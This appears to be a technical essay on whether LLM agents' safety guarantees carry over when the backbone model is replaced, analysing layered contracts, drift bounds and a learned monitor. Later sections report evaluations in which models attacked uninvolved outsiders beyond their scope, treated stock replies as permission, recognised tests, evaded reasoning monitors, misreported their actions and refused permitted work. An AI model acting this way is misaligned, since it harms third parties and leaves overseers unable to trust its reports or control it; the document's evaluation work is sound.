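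Re-weighting can replace new runs of the layer if the layer itself is unchanged, if the old tests covered every type of plan that the new model writes, and if the new model's plans are no harder than the old model's plans of the same type. The last condition is the most doubtful. For example, the old model's hard plans may have involved one change of floor, while the new model's may involve three. If the layer fails on 30% of the new model's hard plans instead of 20%, its overall failure rate is 9.7%, but re-weighting with the old figures would still give 6.7%.

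If the new planner words its plans differently, they may be harder to check with a layer that relies on a separate, unchanged language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that changes in wording can alter a language model's behaviour even if the task stays the same.

A small sample can expose a large error of this kind. If the tester runs the layer on 60 hard plans from the new model, it should fail on about 12 of them if the old rate still holds. At that rate, 20 or more failures would occur only about 1% of the time, so 20 failures would be good evidence that the old rate no longer applies. Exactly 12 failures would be weaker evidence that the old rate still holds, because the 95% confidence interval would include a true rate of 30%.

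Re-weighting also magnifies the uncertainty in the old measurements. Suppose the original test had 1,000 runs in the old model's proportions, with 9 failures on 900 easy plans and 20 failures on 100 hard ones. The upper limits, each at 97.5% confidence, are 1.9% and 29.2%, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence. With 30% hard plans, they give an upper limit of

0.7 × 1.9% + 0.3 × 29.2% = 10.1%,

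well above the estimate of 6.7%. The new mix gives three times the weight to the type of plan that the testers had examined least.

With 500 plans of each type and the same failure rates, the limit would have been 8.8%. To plan for this, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes that testers work out which classes of input would raise the risk most if their frequency changed, and run additional tests on those classes. An operator who expects to replace the model every few months should therefore test more hard plans than the current model's mix of plans would require.

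The new mix is also an estimate. If 120 out of 400 sampled plans are hard, the true share could be from about 26% to 35%, which puts the layer's estimated failure rate between 5.8% and 7.6%. When usage records are short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a range of prior beliefs about usage, because any single one would be hard to defend.

### Which layers a change affects

The factors in B4 follow the order of the layers. If an engineer changes one layer and the robot never replans, the factors for the earlier layers remain valid, but the factors for the changed layer and all later layers are in doubt. The language model runs before all the layers, so replacing it puts every factor in doubt.

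Replacing the model can change a layer's conditional failure rate, even though that rate counts only the runs in which the earlier guarantees held. Those guarantees determine which plans may reach the next layer, but they don't affect how often each kind arrives. In the example above, both the easy and the hard plans may be sound, so the operational layer's conditional failure rate can rise from 2.9% to 6.7%, as its marginal rate does. A conditional rate is certain to stay the same when the mix of plans changes only if the layer is equally likely to fail on every input that meets its assumption.

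An improvement to one layer can even lower the factor for the next. Suppose the old operational layer cancelled every trip through the dim corridor, and a new version correctly allows the robot to go through slowly. The functional layer fails in 4% of runs in good light and 10% of runs in the dim corridor. If a fifth of the runs now go that way, its failure rate rises to

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%,

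although the operational layer keeps its guarantee as often as before and nobody has touched the functional layer.

Later layers can also accept an early error and turn it into a result that is coherent but wrong for the context, according to *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. For example, if the robot's plan confuses two residents with similar names, the later layers may guide it safely to the wrong person. Tests that feed each layer only correct inputs would miss this, so the framework also calls for tests of the complete workflow.

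Replanning carries changes backwards. When the robot finds the delivery point in Room 18 blocked, the language model may have to write a second plan, and the user layer then has a second chance to approve a bad one. Suppose the layer makes this mistake in 2% of its checks, independently each time. If a quarter of all runs need a second plan, it fails in

0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.5%

of runs. If half of them do, it fails in 3.0%. A new motion controller that keeps further away from furniture, and so gives up more often, could cause that increase by itself. The user layer's rate would have changed because of a component two layers further on. Before keeping an earlier layer's rate, testers therefore have to show that the number of plans per run hasn't risen and that the second plans are no harder to check than before.

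### Layers in series and layers as backups

Replacing the model can also change how often the layers fail together. Where every layer must meet its guarantee, assuming independence gives a cautious estimate if the layers share failures, which is why the robot's estimate was 0.787 instead of 0.826.

This caution depends on a pattern of failures that the new model may not share. If its mistakes never affect two layers in the same run, the same marginal rates give only 0.77, and the independence assumption is slightly too optimistic. An operator who used measured co-failures to raise the lower bound from 0.77 to 0.81 must therefore return to B1, with up-to-date marginal rates, until testers have counted the new model's co-failures.

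Overlap is much more dangerous when one check serves as a backup for another. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of 1,000 bad plans. The first check misses 50. If the checks are independent, the second misses 5% of those 50, so on average 2.5 bad plans (0.25%) get through both. But if the second check misses 40% of those 50, 20 bad plans (2%) get through, eight times as many. The second check's overall miss rate can still be 5% if it misses only 30 of the other 950, so testing each check separately would not distinguish the two cases.

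Each layer of the care robot can set speed limits and forbidden zones, and the robot obeys the lowest limit and avoids every zone that any layer forbids. It therefore enters a bathroom only if the user layer and the operational layer both fail to forbid it. A replacement model can leave each layer's failure rate unchanged but make these two layers fail together more often. This raises the overall safety figure, which is the probability that a run meets all three guarantees, but it also makes the robot more likely to enter a bathroom with its cameras on.

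Two checks can fail together even if they have no software in common, because both may find the same plans difficult. Suppose each misses 1% of easy bad plans and 20% of hard ones, and that within each type they fail independently. If 10% of bad plans are hard, each check misses 2.9%, and both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.41%.

For the old model, multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates would have given 0.08%. If 30% of the new model's bad plans are hard, each check misses 6.7% of all its bad plans, and both miss 1.21%. That is roughly triple the share that got past both checks with the old model, although neither check has changed.

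Bensalem and colleagues suggest using a separate motion model for the functional layer and a different language model in each layer that needs one. They concede that some dependence will remain, because leading language models share much of their training data and every layer works on the same plan.

An upgrade can also accidentally remove the checker's independence from the planner. Suppose the user layer's checker already runs on one provider's model, and the operator switches the planner to that same model. The checker may then miss mistakes that it would make itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when a learned model evaluates another system, its evidence is valuable only if it is sufficiently independent of that system.

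### When the structure does not carry over

The claim that the contract structure survives assumes that the new model will produce the same kind of plan as the old one. ScenicProver enforces a similar condition by requiring each component to declare its inputs, outputs, sensors and actions, and the tool's language restricts the component to those. A language model with command-line access has no such restriction.

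Operators often install a new model so that the agent can do more. Suppose the robot can now send messages to residents' families, and the home has no policy for them. The robot could send medical details to the wrong person in a run that meets all three guarantees. The formulas would still give the correct probability that the guarantees hold, but this would no longer be the probability of a safe run. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists new tools, tasks and authority policies, along with model replacement, as changes that need an impact analysis. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, but a change to the robot's physical authority or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

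Passing tests under the old rules is weak evidence that a program will behave correctly under new ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models repeatedly revised programs that decide who has permission to do what. The programs had to pass a full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers introduced a rule that made permission depend on an additional condition, such as the classification of the resource. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had revised, 22 now behaved unsafely. All the original programs remained correct, so the revisions had probably removed something useful that no test had covered. The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had revised tended to refuse permitted work instead, while those that Qwen3 Coder had revised remained correct. The results therefore depended heavily on which model revised the programs, and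 the first set of tests had not revealed this difference.

Delahaye and Caillaud show how to reuse part of the old calculation when a contract turns out to be too narrow. In their example, two suppliers have built components on the assumption that a certain fault never occurs, and the manufacturer then learns that it can. The manufacturer can estimate the probability that the system meets the wider requirement, given that it meets the old contract, and multiply the old result by this number instead of dividing the system into new contracts. For instance, if 98% of the robot's runs that meet the three guarantees also involve no harmful message, the probability of a safe run falls from 0.826 to 0.81. The 98% still needs evidence from runs with the new tool.

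The structure also fails if the new model bypasses a layer. A model that can write and execute code might send a command to the motors without the operational layer's approval. It might also delegate part of the work to another agent. Bensalem and colleagues limit their framework to single agents because the user layer checks one person's authority and does not check messages between agents. They suggest an additional layer that would trace each instruction back to an authorised person. Testers can also search the records of new runs for actions without a matching approval. A single such action shows that the chain of contracts has a gap.

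A new model may also write its plans in a different format. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a guide to using language models to handle faults in industrial equipment, recommends treating the output format as a stable contract. According to the guide, an update is more likely to break the format than to worsen the model's reasoning, and a broken format is easier to detect automatically. The guide also recommends replaying recorded faults at every update and accepting the new model if the validator, which checks the model's answers, approves them.

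Both recommendations are sensible but leave gaps. A plan can have the correct format but a different meaning, for instance if the new model gives speeds in kilometres per hour where the old one used metres per second. The new model might also move "if needed" into a comment field that the safety layers never read, so that the robot brings water to everyone. The recorded cases also need verdicts from people, because the validator's approval cannot show which plans it approves wrongly.

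The claim is weakest when a safety layer runs on the replaced model. If the user layer uses the same language model as the planner, the upgrade changes both the planner and the layer that checks its plans. The wording of the contract still applies, but the layer is a new component. The known failure rates for easy and hard plans are those of the old checker, so they can't be re-weighted for the new one.

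Some guarantees, such as the absence of ethical violations in a plan, require judgement, and testers may use a language model to decide after each run whether the guarantee held. If the upgrade also replaces this judge, the failure count could fall just because the new judge is more lenient. Testers can prevent this by using the old judge to compare the two models. The old judge may be less accurate on the new model's plans, so testers can also have people label a sample of runs from both models to check its accuracy.

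## One set of agent contracts on seven models

The care robot's rates were illustrative, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports measurements from real models. Bhardwaj wrote one contract for an agent that gives financial advice and ran the agent on seven language models from six vendors. The rules stayed the same while the model changed, so the results suggest which numbers an operator could have carried over from one model to another.

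### Four parts and three parameters

A contract in this framework has four parts. Preconditions must hold before a session starts. Invariants are conditions on the agent's state, for example that its output contains no personal data. Governance rules limit its actions, for instance with a spending cap or a list of forbidden tools. Recovery strategies specify what happens after a violation. In the experiments, the software sends the model a new prompt that names the broken rule and asks for a better reply. The preconditions are the contract's assumption, and the invariants and governance rules are its guarantee.

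Each invariant or governance rule is either hard or soft. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract. The agent may break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers in time. Bhardwaj makes this precise with three numbers. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if two statements are true of the sessions whose preconditions hold:

- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
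- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that it keeps falls below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3, consider a contract that has six soft rules. If the agent becomes too chatty at step 4, it still follows five of the six rules, or 83%. This is below the 90% that δ = 0.10 requires, so the agent has until step 7 to recover. With δ = 0.20, the same lapse would not count. If the agent reveals a client's account number at step 4, the session fails whatever happens next.

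The contract's definition doesn't refer to a model, so the contract carries over to a new backbone, as the care robot's contracts did. Recovery is a partial exception. The recovery strategy keeps the same wording, but its success rate depends on the model because the strategy relies on the model to correct itself.

### Hard rules on seven models

Bhardwaj reports a benchmark of 200 scenarios and a separate test of 1,980 sessions. The scenarios are prewritten records of five to eight steps with the violations already marked, and no language model runs in them. The software found every marked violation, which shows only that it applies its own rules consistently.

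The 1,980 sessions used live models, but only the financial contract and ten tasks. Of these, 420 were used to compare all seven models with and without the contract. The rest used only four of the models. Of those, 240 were twice as long, 720 included hostile prompts, and 600 ran with parts of the contract removed.

In the main comparison, each model ran 30 six-turn sessions with the contract in its instructions and 30 without it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every reply against twelve rules.

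| Model | Hard checks passed, with contract | Hard checks passed, without | Soft breaches per session, with contract | Soft breaches per session, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 6.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 98.6% | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.7% | 5.23 | 0.00 |
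| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% | 6.83 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 5.57 | 0.00 |

Hard compliance with the contract ranges from 88% to 100%, but this is the share of individual checks that the agent passed, while p is the share of whole sessions without a breach. The published averages imply six hard rules, and so 36 hard checks per session. If breaches were independent, a model that passes 94.6% of checks would complete only 0.946^36, or 14%, of sessions without a breach, and one that passes 88.2% would complete 1%. Bhardwaj does not report the share of sessions without a breach, so it is unclear whether any of the less compliant models comes near p = 0.99.

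A bound on the failure rate of one model can be badly wrong for another. GPT-5.2 had no hard breaches in 30 sessions, which supports a session failure rate of at most 9.5% at 95% confidence if the sessions are independent. Mistral Large 3 had about 127 hard breaches in its 30 sessions. At least four of those sessions (13%) would have failed however the breaches were distributed, and nearly all would have failed if the breaches were spread independently.

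Size and price were poor predictors of whether a model would comply with the contracts. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, had no recorded violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 had some. However, GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it scored its own outputs.

The models also had different weak points under hostile prompts. Contradictory instructions lowered Llama's hard compliance from 100% to 93.3% but did not change Claude's. Claude's fell from 98.0% to 94.3% on requests at the edge of the rules, which did not affect Llama's. An operator who moved from Claude to Llama and repeated only the test with edge-of-the-rules requests would have missed Llama's drop under contradictory instructions.

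Changing vendors can cause problems before the model replies. The default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40 to 60% of legitimate sessions because the contract contained phrases such as "violated constraints". Bhardwaj had to choose a less restrictive filter and soften the contract's wording.

### Recovery from soft breaches

In the twelve-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from all their soft breaches, Llama from 50% and Mistral from 17%. Bhardwaj shows how such a rate enters a guarantee. If the agent lapses with probability v at each step and recovers with probability r, the chance that it recovers from every lapse in T steps is at least

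1 − T × v × (1 − r).

If the agent lapses in 2% of steps, the formula guarantees 100% over twelve steps for a model that always recovers, 88% at Llama's recovery rate and 80% at Mistral's. An operator who replaced GPT-5.2 with Mistral but kept using GPT-5.2's recovery rate would overstate the guarantee by 20 percentage points. In the actual sessions, the agent lapsed so often that the formula gives a negative value for both Llama and Mistral, and so guarantees nothing.

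The recovery rate also depends on session length. In a separate experiment with six-turn sessions, all four models recovered every time, including Mistral. A rate measured in short sessions therefore may not hold in longer ones, even for the same model.

### The drift bound

An agent can also go wrong gradually. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score D between 0 and 1, which combines the share of rules broken with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and the mix in a reference session. His model of drift has a constant push away from the contract, α, and a pull back towards it, which is γ times the current drift. Random noise of size σ is added:

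dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

The noise averages out to zero, so the average drift m changes at the rate α − γm. It stops changing when the push equals the pull, at

D* = α/γ.

For example, α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10 give D* = 0.20. At a drift of 0.30, the pull is 0.03 and exceeds the push, so drift falls. At 0.10, the pull is only 0.01, so drift rises. The average approaches D* along the curve

m(t) = D* + (m(0) − D*) × e^(−γt).

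The derivation assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant during a session, that the pull is proportional to the drift, and that the session lasts long enough for the average to settle. Even then, D* is only an average, and in the model, drift is above it half the time. The drift score cannot exceed 1, so Bhardwaj's observation that D* is below 1 whenever γ exceeds α adds little. A more useful result limits the chance that drift exceeds D* by more than η to exp(−γη²/σ²), but calculating this limit also requires knowing the noise, σ.

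All three parameters can change with the backbone. The push reflects the model's tendency to drift, the noise includes its randomness, and the pull depends on how well it responds to correction. The next table gives the twelve-turn results, with α calculated from the fitted values of γ and D*.

| Model | Mean drift | Highest drift in a turn | Fitted γ | Implied α | Fitted D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
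| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.349 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 0.054 | 0.259 |

An operator who calculated the bound for Mistral and kept it after switching to GPT-5.2 would promise a long-run drift of 0.26, although GPT-5.2's own fit gives 0.50. The paper's abstract also wrongly gives D* < 0.27 as a general result, since only Mistral's fitted value is that low.

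The fitted values are doubtful. The models that drifted least in the sessions have the highest D*. With γ = 0.02, twelve turns cover only 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21%, of the distance to D*, so the fit extrapolates far beyond the data. Two values of exactly 0.500 also suggest that the fitting procedure hit a preset limit. γ doesn't behave like a recovery rate either, since it is highest for Mistral, which recovered least often.

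A more basic problem is that the measured drift doesn't follow the curve the formula predicts. Under the formula, drift that starts below D* rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. Drift in the other three models also held steady at first and rose later. The sessions therefore provide little evidence that drift would have stopped at D* or at any other level.

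The published drift scores also seem to leave out the mix of actions. GPT-5.2 failed none of its hard checks and 16.9% of its soft ones, an average of 8.45%, and its reported drift in the main comparison is 0.084. Averaging the two failure rates reproduces the drift of all seven models to within rounding. A later paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), reports an incorrect divergence term in a drift computation, which may explain the apparent omission.

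If the score worked as defined, its reference session would have to be replaced whenever the model was. Bhardwaj and colleagues give default weights of 0.6 for broken rules and 0.4 for changes in the mix of actions. A new model that kept every rule but used none of the old model's actions would therefore score 0.4, compared with 0.15 for one that broke a quarter of the rules but kept the old mix of actions.

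### Does finding more violations show more safety?

Bhardwaj considers the soft breaches his central finding. Agents with the contract had five to seven per session, and agents without it had almost none. He argues that the contract reveals existing violations, as a test suite reveals bugs.

But he also scored the sessions that had no contract against the same rules afterwards, and this should have revealed the hidden violations. Taken at face value, the numbers mean that the contract made the agents break more soft rules.

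More likely, the two groups were counted differently. Without the contract, Grok-4 Fast kept 93.9% of its soft rules. With six soft rules and six turns, that is 2.2 breaches per session, but the reported figure is 0.17. With the contract, the same arithmetic gives the reported figure for every model. GPT-5.2's contracted sessions also had almost exactly one soft breach per turn, with very little variation, so one rule seems to fail automatically, perhaps because of how the judge reads it.

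Detecting more violations is not evidence of more safety, because a judge that flagged everything would detect the most. Human labels could show which violations were real. Bhardwaj describes a plan to compare the judge with a human expert on 100 sessions but gives no agreement figures. Compliance with the hard rules is better evidence that the contract helped. The contract raised compliance by 4.5 percentage points for Mistral and 3.2 for Claude, with no significant change for the other five models.

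The number of independent sessions may also be lower than stated. In the 600 sessions run to test removing parts of the contract, Claude's mean drift was 0.121 in all five versions, including one that had no rules left to break. Five separate sets of 30 sessions are unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so these look like the same sessions scored in five ways. The 30 sessions per model and condition are also three repeats of ten tasks, so they give little evidence about other tasks.

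One author did all of this work, including designing the contract, the benchmark and the scores. He at first withheld some formulas and the software under a patent claim, but has since withdrawn the claim and released the software. The exact rates, and the ranking of models with similar results, deserve little confidence. But the difference between 127 hard breaches and none, under the same contract and the same judge, is too large to be chance, and it shows that hard compliance does not carry over between models.

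### Two agents on the same model

Bhardwaj also gave a formula for chains of agents that multiplies their success rates. The formula requires the agents to be independent. He considered this requirement met if they ran on separate instances of a model, though he warned about agents that share one. The later paper tested this with 18,000 runs in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code, not a language model, checked whether each agent had kept its contract.

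When both agents ran Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one failed. The association between their failures was significantly weaker when Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the second agent a different model. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference. An operator who replaces one of two models should therefore expect a change in how often both agents fail together, but using a different vendor does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

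The 90% figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the experiment used a low randomness setting that makes two copies of a model behave more alike. Bhardwaj and colleagues now include the model versions in a certificate's scope and state that the certificate does not transfer to an upgraded model.

### A monitor that learns from traces

A monitor can learn from traces what usually happens next, instead of starting from a written contract. *ProbGuard* (2025), by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, first appeared as *Pro²Guard* and describes such a monitor. The monitor reduces each moment of a run to a simple state, such as "person in the corridor", and estimates from past runs how often each state leads to each other state. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate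 the probability of reaching an unsafe state and can intervene before the agent gets there. In experiments with embodied agents and autonomous driving, the method improved safety while preserving task performance.

The probabilities in the chain mix the model's choices with the reactions of its surroundings:

P(next state | state) = sum over actions of P(action | state) × P(next state | state, action).

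The first factor on the right belongs to the backbone. Suppose the care robot meets someone in the corridor. If it waits, a near-collision follows in 0.2% of cases, and if it drives on, in 10%. The old model waits 95% of the time and the new one 70%:

old model: 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

new model: 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.14%.

If the monitor intervenes when the estimated risk exceeds 2%, the old chain never triggers it here, though the new model's real risk is well above that threshold. Over ten such meetings, the chance of at least one near-collision rises from 7% to 27%. The published material for *ProbGuard* includes the learned chains, so a user could easily load one that came from a different model.

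Bhardwaj contrasts this approach with his own, which he calls proactive because people write the contract before deployment. The rules are written in advance, but his values for compliance, recovery and drift also come from traces of particular models, so both methods need new runs after a replacement.

If the chain recorded actions separately, the operator could re-weight it as with the easy and hard plans. The operator would combine the new model's choices from fresh runs with the old figures for what follows each action. For this to work, "drives on" would have to mean the same speed for both models.

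## Successive models on the same safety tests

Bhardwaj compared models from six vendors, but an operator who updates an agent usually moves to the next model from the same provider. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same safety test on three successive OpenAI models. The test counts the runs in which an agent attacks someone outside its task without being asked to. GPT-5.5 did this in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

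### A hundred simulated hacking exercises

The test grew out of real incidents. In July 2026, AISI was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a practice network that the model was supposed to break into. The model instead targeted an uninvolved programmer in an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software in the hope that the real target will install it.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeatable test that AISI built for such attacks. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent has already failed several attempts at a hard security exercise. Its instructions list the networks it may attack, and internet access appears to be on by accident. A second model, Claude Opus 5, simulates the environment by inventing a plausible response to every command, so nothing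 reaches a real machine. AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and recorded how far each run went. The headline figures count the runs that reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity. The figures therefore describe the language model without any safety layer, and a deployed agent should fail less often.

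Each of the 100 scenarios was run five times, so the 500 runs are not independent trials. The most cautious approach is to count each scenario as one trial, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 20% to 39% for Astra and 2% to 13% for Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. A later AISI count gives 32% for Astra over 300 runs and 7% for Sol over 500.

In the same count, GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs. By the formula for clean records, this supports an upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate at 95% confidence if the runs are independent, or 3% if each scenario counts as only one trial. Either limit could have been a correct certificate for GPT-5.5, but the next model had a failure rate of 7%, and the one after that failed in almost a third of its runs.

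A change in the instructions had an even larger effect. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If an operator replaces the model and rewrites the prompt in the same release, a new test cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

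In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The test software answers every question with the same message, which tells the agent to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs. Many automated agents use stock replies like this. The reply was harmless with the two older models because they never asked, but after the update it could set off an attack, even though no one had edited that part of the software.

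The comparison is uncertain mainly because Astra often noticed the simulation. In 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. A model that expects no one to be hurt may attack more readily, so some of the increase could come from Astra being better at detecting simulations, but Souly and colleagues can't say how much. They point out that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that it cited nonexistent flaws in the simulation. The attacks broke the instructions whether or not Astra believed the targets were real.

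### Eight models from two developers

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. The table lists each developer's models in order of release.

| Developer | Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
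| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

An operator who moved from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have seen the rate rise more than sevenfold, to 60%. Moving on to Mythos 5.1, whose name suggests a minor revision, would have cut it to 1 run in 300.

Each rate combines the model's willingness to attack with its skill:

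P(attack) = P(model tries) × P(model gets that far, given that it tries).

Suppose a model tries in 40% of runs and delivers the code in 5% of those attempts, so its measured rate is 2%. A successor that tries just as often but delivers the code in 80% of its attempts has a measured rate of 32%, even though it is no more willing to try.

Something like this probably happened between GPT-5.5 and its successors. Judging by their reasoning, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly failed to complete attacks because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other five models mostly gave up because the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5's clean record was therefore partly due to inability, which the next model might not share. The earlier stages of the runs gave some warning, since every model except Opus 5.5 at least sometimes developed and tested an attack on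 an outsider. Testers who record the furthest stage each run reaches, as AISI did, can see that a zero at the last stage comes from a lack of skill.

Opus 4.8 writes much longer reasoning than the other seven models, and in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its context window before reaching the turn limit. Its 8% result could therefore be too low, and the increase from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 could be smaller than measured. The same limits can give one model a shorter test than another. AISI has also reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability.

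The fall after Mythos 5 is uncertain for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). The later Anthropic models did so far more often, and a model that suspects such a test generally holds back. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or only better at recognising the test. Suspecting a test may make a model look better than it would in use, whereas the error in Astra's case, where a model thinks its victims are fake, may make it look worse.

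Asking a new model what it would do costs much less than several hundred runs, but it would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaved when Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident. They started from a point just before the attack and edited the model's notes to include up to 16 clarifications, for example that the programmer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it then usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. When they let it carry on with its task under all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would cause harm.

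### Developers' own measurements

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents released with a model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra in its system card as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but the results of AISI's test suggest the opposite.

OpenAI reports that, when tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) for cyber requests, Sol refused 59% and Astra 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, though the figures come from the company that sells the model. OpenAI also checks each new model against jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. If this test includes such jailbreaks, the gain against new ones is likely to be smaller.

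In another comparison, OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding tasks with each model and counted the runs in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, repeats the system card's figures of 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra over 54,218 tasks. Although the total fell, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials went up. An operator worried mainly about stolen credentials would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the total.

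OpenAI's result and AISI's can both be right, because they describe different inputs. On ordinary coding tasks the flag rate fell from 0.13% to 0.06%. On hard security exercises with an apparent way out, the attack rate rose from 6.3% to 29.2%. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the two kinds of failure count equally, and that a share x of an agent's work resembles AISI's scenarios. Astra's overall failure rate is lower than Sol's only if

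0.072% × (1 − x) > 22.9% × x,

which requires x to be below about 0.3%. For an agent that writes ordinary business software, the update may well have been an improvement. For one that tests networks for weaknesses, it was probably a change for the worse.

AISI's experts also needed more time to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. Between two generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. AISI still found a way past every system it tested. This comparison is less exact than one using a fixed set of prompts, because the experts gain experience from one model to the next. Developers also strengthen their filters between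 releases, so part of the gain may come from the safeguards around the model.

### An update that failed its own re-measurement

In September 2026 OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of this kind of result. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October for longer tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes exceeded its permissions and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

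Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily is more useful but may also be less inclined to stop at a boundary. That would fit AISI's scenarios, where all the permitted routes have already failed and only a persistent agent looks for another.

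Judging by the version number alone, an operator using Srivastava's grades could easily have classed the change from 6 to 6.1 as minor. But even a minor change calls for a retest, and here the retest was enough to stop the release. Neither news report gives failure rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Resistance to jailbreaks had declined, so OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries. An operator should therefore rely only on jailbreak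 figures OpenAI measured after this adjustment. thezvi argues that unchanged scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as the models grow more capable.

### Two versions of GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version was safer by two measures. It answered 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%, and a well-known jailbreak worked in 31% of attempts, down from 78%. But its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

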